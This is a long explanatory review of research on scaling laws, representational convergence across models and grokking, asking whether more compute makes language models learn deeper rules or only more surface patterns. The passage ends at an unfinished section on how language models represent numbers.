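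If the theory is right, the sizes of such clusters should follow the same power law as the quanta. The average loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the sizes should fall with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two slopes are compatible, but the test is weak because slopes within that uncertainty imply loss exponents anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Tenfold growth in the number of quanta would remove 9% of the remaining loss at the low end of that range and 64% at the high end. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* adds that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise.

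### The same curve from correlations alone

Other theories start from the covariance of the data rather than from skills. The covariance is a table of how strongly each pair of measurements, such as the brightness of two pixels, varies together. We can use this table to calculate the main patterns of variation, and their strengths, listed from strongest to weakest, are called the spectrum. In natural photographs, the spectrum falls off roughly as a power law, almost regardless of what the picture shows.

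In the simplest case, a predictor learns the n strongest patterns and misses the rest, so its error is the sum of the strengths of the patterns it missed. If the strength of the k-th pattern falls as k^−(α+1), the error falls as n^−α. The arithmetic is the same as in the quantization model, with patterns of variation in place of skills. Sharma and Kaplan used geometry to reach a related result, that the exponent is about 4/d if the data vary in only d independent ways, or dimensions. An exponent of 0.34 would then mean about 12 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.083 would mean about 48.

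Maloney, Roberts and Sully worked out an exactly solvable version of the spectral theory that gives a joint law for parameters and data. Their network has random features, which means its internal units keep their random starting values and training only adjusts how the network combines them. Such a network can't develop a better representation of its input, yet its loss still falls as a power law.

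A power law in the loss can't show that a model has learned anything beyond correlations, which is a serious objection to treating scaling laws as evidence of depth. Suppose someone generated random data with the same spectrum as natural language but no grammar, arithmetic or characters with motives. A large model trained on this data would become excellent at predicting it, and its loss would follow the same kind of curve, but nobody would call the model intelligent.

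A model that learns grammar can follow the same curve, so the objection doesn't show that language models learn only correlations. It also relies on theories of networks with fixed features. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* argues that such theories are of limited use for understanding language models, which develop their own representations of syntax and meaning during training.

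Networks may show power-law scaling even when their training data contains no power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) accepts that in simple kinds of regression, power-law scaling comes from a power law in the data. But in some of its experiments, networks trained on sequences made by random walks on graphs showed power-law scaling although the data had no explicit power-law structure. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic features of the set-up determine the exponents. One such feature is softmax, the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Different data or a different architecture would then change only the constants that multiply the power laws. If this is right, we can learn almost nothing from the exponent about what is in the text.

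### Predicting the exponent from measurements of text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws* makes the most testable proposal, because it calculates an exponent from two measurements of real text before comparing it with training runs.

One measurement is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The researchers count how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, subtract the count expected by chance, and measure the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Its strength falls as n^−β, where β is a property of the text, unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula. The other measurement is how much extra context helps predict the next token. Given the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next one falls toward a minimum as n grows, and the gap above that minimum shrinks as n^−γ.

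With P training tokens, chance fluctuations in the counts have a size of about 1/√P. A correlation at distance n stands out once n^−β is larger than that, so the distance over which a model can use context grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

L − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

where L∞ is the irreducible loss. The researchers tested the prediction on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The measured rows below give 95% confidence intervals for fits to the first 5, 8 or 12 points of the loss curve.

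| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (benefit of longer context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (weakening of correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured, 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | not measured |

For TinyStories, the central prediction for the exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and remove about 35% of the remaining loss. The measured exponent drifts towards the lower edge of the predicted range as the fit includes larger training sets. The researchers expect the prediction to break down somewhat at those sizes, because the usable context approaches the maximum length the model can read.

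When the fits use the same number of points, the measured intervals for the two collections don't overlap. This is evidence against all text sharing one exponent, but two small datasets aren't enough to be conclusive.

This result gives the objection from correlations less support than it first seems to. Counts of token pairs are a very shallow statistic, but the formula holds only if a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach. According to the paper, shallow networks, methods with fixed features and simple tables of word sequences should fail at this. In a GPT-2-style transformer on TinyStories, the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached their floors faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires. So simple correlations may determine how fast a model learns, even when learning that fast takes a network that can learn richer structure.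 The exponent doesn't show whether that richer structure consists of general rules or many specific phrases.

The measurements have weak points. Nobody can count every possible context of ten or more tokens, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. The prediction therefore isn't wholly independent of neural networks, although several architectures gave consistent values. For WikiText, they estimated γ from three data points and β from six. They tested LLaMA-style models, which are scaled-down versions of Meta's open Llama design, only on TinyStories. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas companies now train on trillions of tokens with context windows of more than 100,000. The theory covers only cases where the amount of data limits performance, so it doesn't predict what a larger model gains from the same text.

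### Why text keeps offering more to learn

Loss can follow a power law over many orders of magnitude only if the data doesn't run out of learnable features. One explanation for why it doesn't run out is that the world divides into ever finer categories and parts. Animals divide into classes, orders, families and species, and a book divides into chapters, scenes and sentences. Each finer distinction matters less often than the broader one above it, but there are many more fine distinctions than broad ones.

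Suppose each distinction splits into ten finer ones, and each level as a whole carries 83% as much predictive information as the level above. Learning one more level then multiplies the number of distinctions a model knows by roughly ten and cuts its remaining loss by 17%. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.08, like the one for the Pythia models. If the lower levels carried far less information, a small model would learn nearly all the predictive information in the text. If each level carried much more than the one above, almost all the information would lie in details too fine for any model to learn, and the text would look like noise.

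Data can have power-law statistics even when its structure is simple. For example, a file that mixes the results of many biased coins can have them if the biases range from one in two to one in a billion. Once a model has learned one number for each coin, it has nothing left to learn. Natural text offers more to learn because it comes from many separate subjects, such as chemistry, gossip and tax law, each with its own fine detail.

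This account gives us more reason than the spectrum alone to think that larger models learn something real, but little reason to think that what they add is deeper. Models first learn the distinctions near the top of the hierarchy, which explain the most cases, and larger models mostly add finer ones.

Some deep rules don't fit into a hierarchy. The mathematics of exponential growth applies to bacteria, debts and epidemics, and a model might learn about all three separately before finding what they share. That discovery would be a clear case of deeper structure, but it could easily lower the average loss by too little to detect.

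The order in which a model learns skills also depends on what developers put into the training data. Advanced mathematics is rare on the web, so a model trained on unfiltered pages would learn it late. If developers add mathematical text, the model learns the same skills with much less compute. A skill's place in this order therefore partly reflects the developers' choice of text and is weak evidence of how fundamental the skill is.

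### More compute on the same text

Models trained with more compute usually also train on more text, so their lower loss may just reflect facts that a smaller dataset lacked. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) ruled this out by fixing the training data at 200 million tokens of web text and using far more compute than developers normally would for that amount of data.

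With ordinary settings, the extra compute soon made models worse at predicting unseen text. A model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes over the training text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The likely cause is overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training text.

The researchers then turned up weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. Larger models now always did better, and their losses fitted

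L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. That gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. By the usual formula for compute, one such run at 1.4 billion parameters, with eight passes over the text, took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly 1,100 times what a single pass would take with a model sized by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models from different random starting points, with the text in different orders, and averaged their raw outputs before turning them into probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single regularised model of any size.

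| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with ordinary settings | 3.75 | 42.5 |
| Single model, strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 30.9 |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28.2 |
| Unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 23.8 |

Only the first row is a loss that a real model reached. The others are limits from fitted curves, and the last comes from a curve fitted to the limits of other curves. A model with ordinary settings would need 5.17 times as much text, just over a billion tokens, to match the last row. The best ensemble the researchers trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. Its data saving was smaller, at 3.75-fold, but that figure doesn't rely on an infinite limit.

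This result is the cleanest evidence that compute can extract more structure from the same text. A good part of the gain came from better technique, though, since more compute made the models worse without the stronger weight decay.

The researchers also tested distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They trained a single model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and new text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and beat the estimated limit for a single regularised model. A network of that size evidently had room for the extra structure, but ordinary training on the original text hadn't produced it.

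It is harder to tell what kind of structure this was. Kim and colleagues point to theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a single network learns only one of several useful features and an ensemble combines what different networks learned. Averaging also cancels some of the networks' individual mistakes. Neither explanation requires any network to have found a more general rule. The lower losses did carry over to three sets of questions about science and everyday physical situations, on which the best ensemble scored 9% higher on average than the best model without strong regularisation. But these questions are fairly easy, and web text covers their topics well.

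In the quantization model, repeated passes over the same data don't supply new rare skills, an assumption that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses to derive a joint law for parameters and data. But the number of skills a network learns depends on D/τ, the amount of data divided by the number of examples needed to learn a skill, so a fivefold saving in data is equivalent to needing a fifth as many examples of each skill. Kim and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. When they ran the same comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, all their recipes improved with data at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. The better recipes seem to have moved models further down the same list of skills. A network that finds rules should need fewer examples, but so should one that simply overfits less.

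### Sudden abilities

The average loss falls smoothly, but performance on particular tasks sometimes jumps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that large models had and smaller ones lacked, which they called emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score the tasks may create the jumps, so a jump may not mean that a model has discovered a rule.

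Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, succeeds on 11% of the questions. At 90% per token it succeeds on 35%, and at 99% it succeeds on 90%. The all-or-nothing score makes steady improvement on each token look like a sudden gain in ability.

This can't explain every jump. In the odd-or-even experiment, the loss on each subtask dropped abruptly, even though loss reflects partial improvement. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* also cites a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that weren't visible in the average.

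Whether a model's performance truly jumps or improves gradually is only weak evidence of whether it has found deeper structure. A model can learn a single fact abruptly, so a real jump needn't mean that it has found a rule. Learning a rule can also improve performance gradually if the task needs several other skills. To tell whether a model has learned a rule, researchers have to test it on cases that memorised examples don't cover, or look at how the network does the calculation.

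*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) makes a related distinction between two claims. The first, that error falls as a power law of compute, is falsifiable because another training run could contradict it. The second, stronger claim is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. The paper argues that this claim isn't falsifiable, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model doesn't show an ability, a supporter can always say that it will come at a larger scale.

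The stronger claim might be testable with the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues propose that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often the skill behind it would help predict the training text. But researchers would have to name the skill before any model had learned it, and the clustering method works only on tokens that a model already predicts well.

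## Do larger models converge on the same representations?

A loss curve can't show what a model has learned, so researchers also check whether separately trained models end up with similar representations. If a model trained only on photographs and one trained only on text organise things in the same way, the quirks of either model can't easily explain the similarity. Both might be learning about the world that people photograph and write about.

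*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks with different designs, training tasks and kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality, and that this convergence increases with scale. Reality here means, roughly, which events happen in the world and which tend to happen together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences.

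The idea that larger models converge on the same representations dates from early 2023, when scaling was clearly making models better at many tasks and nobody knew why. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student, began meeting regularly around that time with Phillip Isola, the head of his laboratory. If they are right, extra compute does more than help models learn additional facts, because very different models would all be approaching the same general account of the world.

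### Comparing models whose numbers don't match

Suppose that two models produce these (invented) representations of four inputs:

| Input | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (1, 5, 1) |
| Dog | (1, 2) | (2, 7, 3) |
| Car | (10, 1) | (5, 1, 3) |
| Lorry | (10, 2) | (6, 3, 5) |

The lists have different lengths, and no number in one corresponds to a particular number in the other, so we have to compare the distances between the four inputs within each model instead. In the first model, the cat is 1 unit from the dog and 9 from the car. In the second, it is 3 units from the dog and 6 from the car. Both models place the cat closest to the dog and the car closest to the lorry.

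Huh and colleagues' main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, they find the k nearest other inputs in each model, count how many appear in both sets, and divide by k. The score is the average over all n inputs:

score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in model A, and N_B(i) is the set in model B. With k = 1, the two models in the table get the maximum score of 1. In the first model, the car is nine times as far from the cat as the dog is, and in the second it is only twice as far, but this difference does not affect the score.

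The same method works for an image model and a language model if each picture has a caption. The researchers give the pictures to the image model and the captions to the language model, then check whether pictures that are close together in the image model's representations have captions that are close together in the language model's.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. They also counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model solved, treating a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. The models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

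This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Sixty of the 78 models were fairly small networks that differed mainly in their training images, and some of the image collections were synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic patterns may be both weak and unusual for reasons unrelated to its size.

The researchers then compared image models with language models from three families, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the image models' arrangement of the pictures, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models with a closer match also did better on common-sense and school mathematics questions. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so this doesn't show that a closer match causes better performance.

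The highest score between images and text was 0.16, meaning that the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would agree on about 0.1 of the ten, so the result is far above chance, but the models still disagree about more than eight neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

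Their choice of measure also affected the result. They first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours because, they reasoned, the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence was always stronger for agreement about close neighbours than for agreement about all pairs.

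### Why models might converge

The paper suggests that models trained on more tasks develop more similar representations, because fewer representations work for every task. A model that only has to tell cats from cars could rely on fur, wheels or the usual background. If it must also count animals, judge distances and describe scenes, far fewer representations would work. A language model learns many tasks at once because it is trained to predict varied text.

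Size may also help models converge. If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to be able to express something close to it, while small networks may settle on different approximations. Huh and colleagues also argue that training favours simple solutions, and that this bias gets stronger in larger networks. Without this bias, a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways. They support these explanations with earlier research but don't test them separately.

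They also work out what models would converge on in an idealised world. There, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best possible network gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to its pointwise mutual information:

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Suppose snow appears in 1% of scenes, skis appear in 1%, and both appear in 0.5%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes. They actually appear together 50 times as often, so the similarity is ln 50, or about 3.9. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures and descriptions would have the same co-occurrence probabilities. An image model and a text model would then both learn the value 3.9, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

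Huh and colleagues tested this on colours. They counted how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs and used the counts to arrange the colours in space. They also arranged 20 colour words using two language models' representations of them. Both methods placed similar-looking colours close together, roughly matching human perception.

The paper proposes that language models and image models can converge only as far as text and images share information. A caption can't contain everything a person sees in a total solar eclipse, and belief in freedom of speech is harder to express plainly in a picture than in a sentence. Consistent with this proposal, longer and more detailed captions increased the agreement between the two kinds of models.

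Even complete convergence of this kind would not show that models had learned why things occur together, because pointwise mutual information only records which things do. In the idealised world, two models could represent the relationship between snow and skis identically without either having learned why people ski on snow. Correlations alone could therefore produce the convergence, and the same objection applies to scaling laws.

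### Larger models look more alike by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that larger models tend to have wider representations, meaning that each contains more values.

Take two unrelated models with widths d_x and d_y, and run n inputs through both. Many similarity measures use the cross-covariance, a table of how strongly each value in one model varies with each value in the other. In a finite sample, the entries won't be exactly zero. If the values within each model are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, each squared entry averages 1/(n − 1). The table has d_x · d_y entries, so the expected total (its energy) is

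d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs and two models of width 1,024, that comes to about 1,025. With two models of width 4,096, it rises to about 16,400, even though the models are just as unrelated. CKA partly corrects for this by dividing by each model's similarity to itself, but its chance level still grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of width to number of inputs (d/n).

Random vectors with very many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so in a very wide model with random representations, each input is similar only to itself. Any two such models have nearly the same table of similarities, which gives them a high CKA score. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA can approach 1 as width grows even when the models share only a weak signal. In one version of their example, CKA approaches 1 although the true value is 0.25.

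The other reason is depth. A network produces a new representation at each layer, and researchers usually don't know which layers to compare. They often try every pair of layers and report the highest score. With M pairs, the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

μ + Cσ √(log M)

Here μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while a 32-layer and a 40-layer model have 1,280. The additional pairs make a high score by chance more likely and raise the limit on the excess by about 20%.

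Neighbour overlap suffers much less from both problems. Each model picks k neighbours from the n − 1 other inputs, so the chance that a neighbour in one model is also a neighbour in the other is

k / (n − 1)

For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this chance score is just under 0.01, whatever the width. If the inputs count as independent, chance scores vary by about 0.001, so searching through a thousand unrelated layer pairs for the best match would raise the score only to about 0.013. Chance can't explain a score of 0.16, even with a search through layers.

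### What remains after shuffling

To correct any similarity measure for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. This removes any real connection between pictures and captions but keeps the width, number of layers and number of inputs the same. They recompute the similarity score after each of a few hundred shuffles. When the original score was the maximum over all layer pairs, they use the same shuffle for every layer and take the maximum again.

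The threshold τ is the score that shuffled data exceed about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. An original score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60, for example, becomes 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same model families and number of Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. The table shows the correlation between how well a language model predicts text and how similar it is to image models. The row for Procrustes distance, which compares the overall shape of two sets of vectors after rotating one to fit the other, uses fewer models.

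| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version that corrects for sampling bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global measures lose most of their trend with capability, while neighbour overlap keeps almost all of it. Gröger and colleagues say calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase, which seems slightly too strong for a correlation of 0.45. They also found that all 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. So image and language models share some global structure, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

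Huh and colleagues' main results still hold after the correction because they used neighbour overlap, but their broader claim that models increasingly measure distance in the same way does not. Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that gives weight only to extremely close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1, but most model pairs scored no better with the real captions than with shuffled ones. The models seemed to place the same inputs close together but at different distances, as in the cat and dog example. However, this test may be too insensitive to be conclusive, because when nearly every score is close to 1, real similarity can raise it only slightly.

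The researchers call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, because it concerns relations between things. It says that capable models converge on which inputs they represent as near each other. The researchers found the same pattern with video models, but the trend was clear only for the larger ones, probably because the smaller ones limited how well any language model could match them.

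The gains in agreement were also largest in small neighbourhoods. With 100 neighbours, agreement levelled off among the larger models. This fits the idea that larger models mostly add finer distinctions to the broad ones that smaller models already represent.

### Models agree less about similar sentences

Wu and Khosla (2026) at first seem to have found the opposite in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 text models, from BERT and GPT-2 to newer models with about seven billion parameters, on 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections. For each model, they ranked all pairs of sentences from closest to farthest apart. They then measured how well the models' rankings agreed.

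The average correlation over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. It was 0.31 for pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 2,000 nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models, and about 0.10 for the nearest 50. For example, two models might both represent a recipe as very different from a court judgment but differ in which of two soup recipes they place closer to a third.

Both findings can be true, because Wu and Khosla measured how much pairs of models agree, whereas Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement changes as models become more capable. For example, if local agreement rose from 0.05 among weak models to 0.15 among strong ones while global agreement stayed at 0.5, only local agreement would rise with capability, but it would still be much lower than global agreement at every level.

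The studies also measured different things. Neighbour overlap measures whether an input has the same neighbours in both models, while Wu and Khosla test whether models rank nearby pairs in the same order of distance. Their low local correlations fit with Gröger and colleagues' finding that local distances differ between models.

Part of the drop may come from how Wu and Khosla selected the pairs. They included a pair if its sentences were close in either model, which brings in many pairs that are close in one model and distant in the other and tends to lower the correlation. But they found the same pattern when they gave closer pairs gradually more weight instead of using a cutoff. They also constructed an example with perfect local agreement and global agreement of only 0.14, so the measure doesn't always favour global structure.

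### Comparisons with people and brains

If models converge on a representation of reality, and brains represent the same reality, models should become more like brains as they improve. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives this prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues cite similarities between networks and brains as evidence for it.

Researchers often test whether a model represents things as the brain does by fitting a regression that predicts brain recordings from the model's representation. A wider model gives the regression more variables, so the predictions can improve even if the model is no more like a brain. Gröger and colleagues cite 2024 work by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that fits with many dimensions can inflate the scores and may fail to identify models that really resemble brains. Larger models are usually wider, so width may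 explain part of any apparent improvement with scale. One remedy is to use the same number of dimensions for every model. The effect of scale should then shrink if width was responsible for the improvement.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) avoided this problem by using ten ratings per word for every model. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from eight stories told in Mandarin. The ten properties they rated included perception, movement, emotion and whether the word had to do with living things. The researchers also used magnetoencephalography to record the brain's magnetic fields in one person telling the stories and 22 people listening to them. They then tested how far the ratings could explain the match between the speaker's and listeners' brain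 activity, beyond what the sounds of speech explained.

Ratings from people and from models both explained part of the match. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, and so was the brain activity those ratings explained. People and models differed most in animacy, emotion and social meaning. This fits better with the idea that models miss something people learn from dealing with one another than with the common theory that human concepts depend on having a body, which would lead us to expect the largest gaps in perception and movement.

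This is some evidence that better models have more human-like concepts, but weak evidence about the effect of compute, because the five models differ in training data and methods as well as size. A model could also learn to give human-like ratings from text or post-training without its internal representations becoming more human-like.

### Could shared data explain the agreement?

Two models may agree because they learned from the same material. Developers of large language models draw heavily on the same public websites, books and code. If many pages repeat the false claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, models trained on them will tend to learn the same association, and their agreement won't be evidence that the claim is true. More compute may make a model better at reproducing the patterns in this shared text.

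Agreement between text models and image models is better evidence, since a model trained only on photographs can't have learned the claim from text. But people choose what goes into both kinds of data, and they write about and photograph weddings, dogs and famous buildings far more often than patches of soil.

Some evidence suggests that training data matter a good deal. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures paired with descriptions, matched language models more closely than the other image models did, and the match weakened after further training on image classification. On the other hand, Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a simple learned connection to join part of a network trained on everyday objects to part of another trained on places. The combined network still performed well, so networks can develop compatible representations from different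 collections of photographs. However, the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, and early layers tend to detect simple features such as edges.

Huh, Gröger, Wu and their colleagues all compared existing models, so they couldn't control the training data. A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on datasets with no common sources, then check whether agreement between their representations still grew with compute. Until someone does this, shared data remains a serious alternative explanation for the agreement, especially between text models.

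The inputs used for the comparison also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that the evidence for convergence is overwhelming, but argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain it fully, because every representation also depends on the input. If half the test pictures show cats and half show lorries, almost any competent model will separate the two groups, so the models' representations will be similar in that respect.

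Wu and Khosla tested what the agreement depends on by changing the sentences. In one experiment, they gave both models the same lists of invented words, which had no meaning or sentence structure. The correlation between the models was still 0.31, compared with 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words. The models may have been responding in similar ways to spelling or word length. A shared understanding of the world can't explain this agreement, because the words had no meaning.

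In another experiment, one model received the original sentences and the other received altered versions. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed how well the models' representations agreed, so for these sentences the agreement evidently came mostly from shared words. A useful model of the world would have to distinguish the two situations. The two models may do so in ways that this test missed because it averaged each model's representations over all the words in a sentence.

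Vocabulary didn't explain all of the agreement, though. Agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when the alteration changed the logic of a sentence, for example by replacing "nobody" with "a person". Scrambling the words reduced it from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing only reduced it to 0.44. Models also agreed about as well on sets of sentences with the same meaning as on varied sentences, which suggests that they share more than a rough division into topics. Text models evidently share some structure related to meaning, but we can't tell how much from a high similarity score alone.

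### Similar representations, different abilities

Models with similar representations can still use them differently. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) cites a study by Usama and Chang in which the CKA similarity between models was 0.875 just before they committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards. The models were also slightly more alike on problems they all failed (0.897) than on problems they solved (0.830). If greater similarity came from a better grasp of reality, we would expect the opposite. Width may inflate the individual scores, but it can't easily explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, since a model's width normally stays the same from one layer to the next.

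Chen and colleagues argue that what a model can do also depends on how it accesses earlier information. A model that compresses its input into a fixed number of values will eventually lose exact details, however good its representations are. In one of their small experiments, a model with a 64-number memory got 99.4% of exact-recall questions wrong. Adding one layer that could access the full input reduced the errors to zero. That layer also gave the model more memory, so the two models weren't equally matched, but the result shows that an ability can depend on a model's design as well as the quality of its representations.

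They also report that agreement between images and text falls substantially when researchers search among millions of candidates instead of about a thousand. Some decline is inevitable because a larger collection contains many more near matches, so two models must make finer distinctions to choose the same ones. Still, the original test was fairly easy with only about a thousand candidates, yet its best score was only 0.16.

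### Does a shared pattern represent reality?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that even perfect agreement wouldn't establish what the models represent. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We would normally say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person made no mistake.

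Similarity scores also can't show what a model's vectors represent. In the table of four inputs, we could swap the cat with the car and the dog with the lorry, and every distance within each model would stay the same, so the distances can't determine which vector represents a cat. In a language model, a pattern of activity might stand for dogs, for the word "dog", or for the kind of web page that mentions dogs. Two models could match closely under any of these interpretations.

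Huh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They define reality statistically, and say that an event can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. They also present their mathematical account as only one candidate for what models converge on. Landau and Keren accept that this supports the more modest claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. But they point out that Huh and colleagues also compare their hypothesis to the much stronger claim that science is converging on the truth.

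The modest claim, that larger models find the same statistical regularities in different kinds of data, matters more for understanding what additional compute achieves. If it is true, these models have found shared structure, whatever philosophers conclude about its meaning. The evidence supports the claim for close neighbours, the items a model represents as most similar, but it doesn't establish that the regularities are rules rather than associations.

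Landau and Keren suggest studying what a model does with its representations. Many philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on its function, and on Nicholas Shea's account, learning can give it that function, as evolution can. We would have stronger reason to think a pattern of activity represents dogs if later parts of the network used it to answer questions about dogs, and if changing it made those answers wrong. Researchers can test this by tracing and altering the calculations inside a single model.

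## Do larger models learn underlying rules or more surface patterns?

Researchers can detect shortcuts, patterns that work on familiar cases but not in general, by testing a model on unfamiliar problems or by tracing and altering its internal calculations. They have found rules in some networks and shortcuts in others, but most of them studied only one model size, so their results don't directly show what more compute does.

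### From memorised answers to a rule

The clearest case of a network replacing memorised answers with a rule comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (9 + 7 = 4 on a twelve-hour clock). In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on half of all division problems modulo 97. Within about 1,000 training steps, a network answered nearly all of those problems correctly but did badly on the other half. After close to a million steps, it answered nearly all of the unseen problems correctly too. The researchers called this delayed jump grokking.

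Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 addition problems modulo 113. The network placed each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers became a rotation. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represented a and b by their sines and cosines and combined them using a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

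It then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. It did this for several values of k at once, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another.

The network developed this procedure gradually while it still relied on memorised answers. Its accuracy on unseen problems jumped only later, when training removed those answers. Weight decay caused the change because it penalises large parameters, and the procedure works with smaller parameters than a memorised table of sums.

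In Power and colleagues' experiment, extra compute alone led a network to find a deeper regularity. The network first memorised the answers to its training problems, and after roughly a thousand times as many steps on the same data, it could also solve new ones. However, the conditions were unusually favourable because one short rule explained every example and the network saw the same few thousand problems again and again. Language models see most of their text only a few times, and much of it has no short rule behind it. The main experiments also varied the length of training rather than the size of the network.

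### How language models represent numbers

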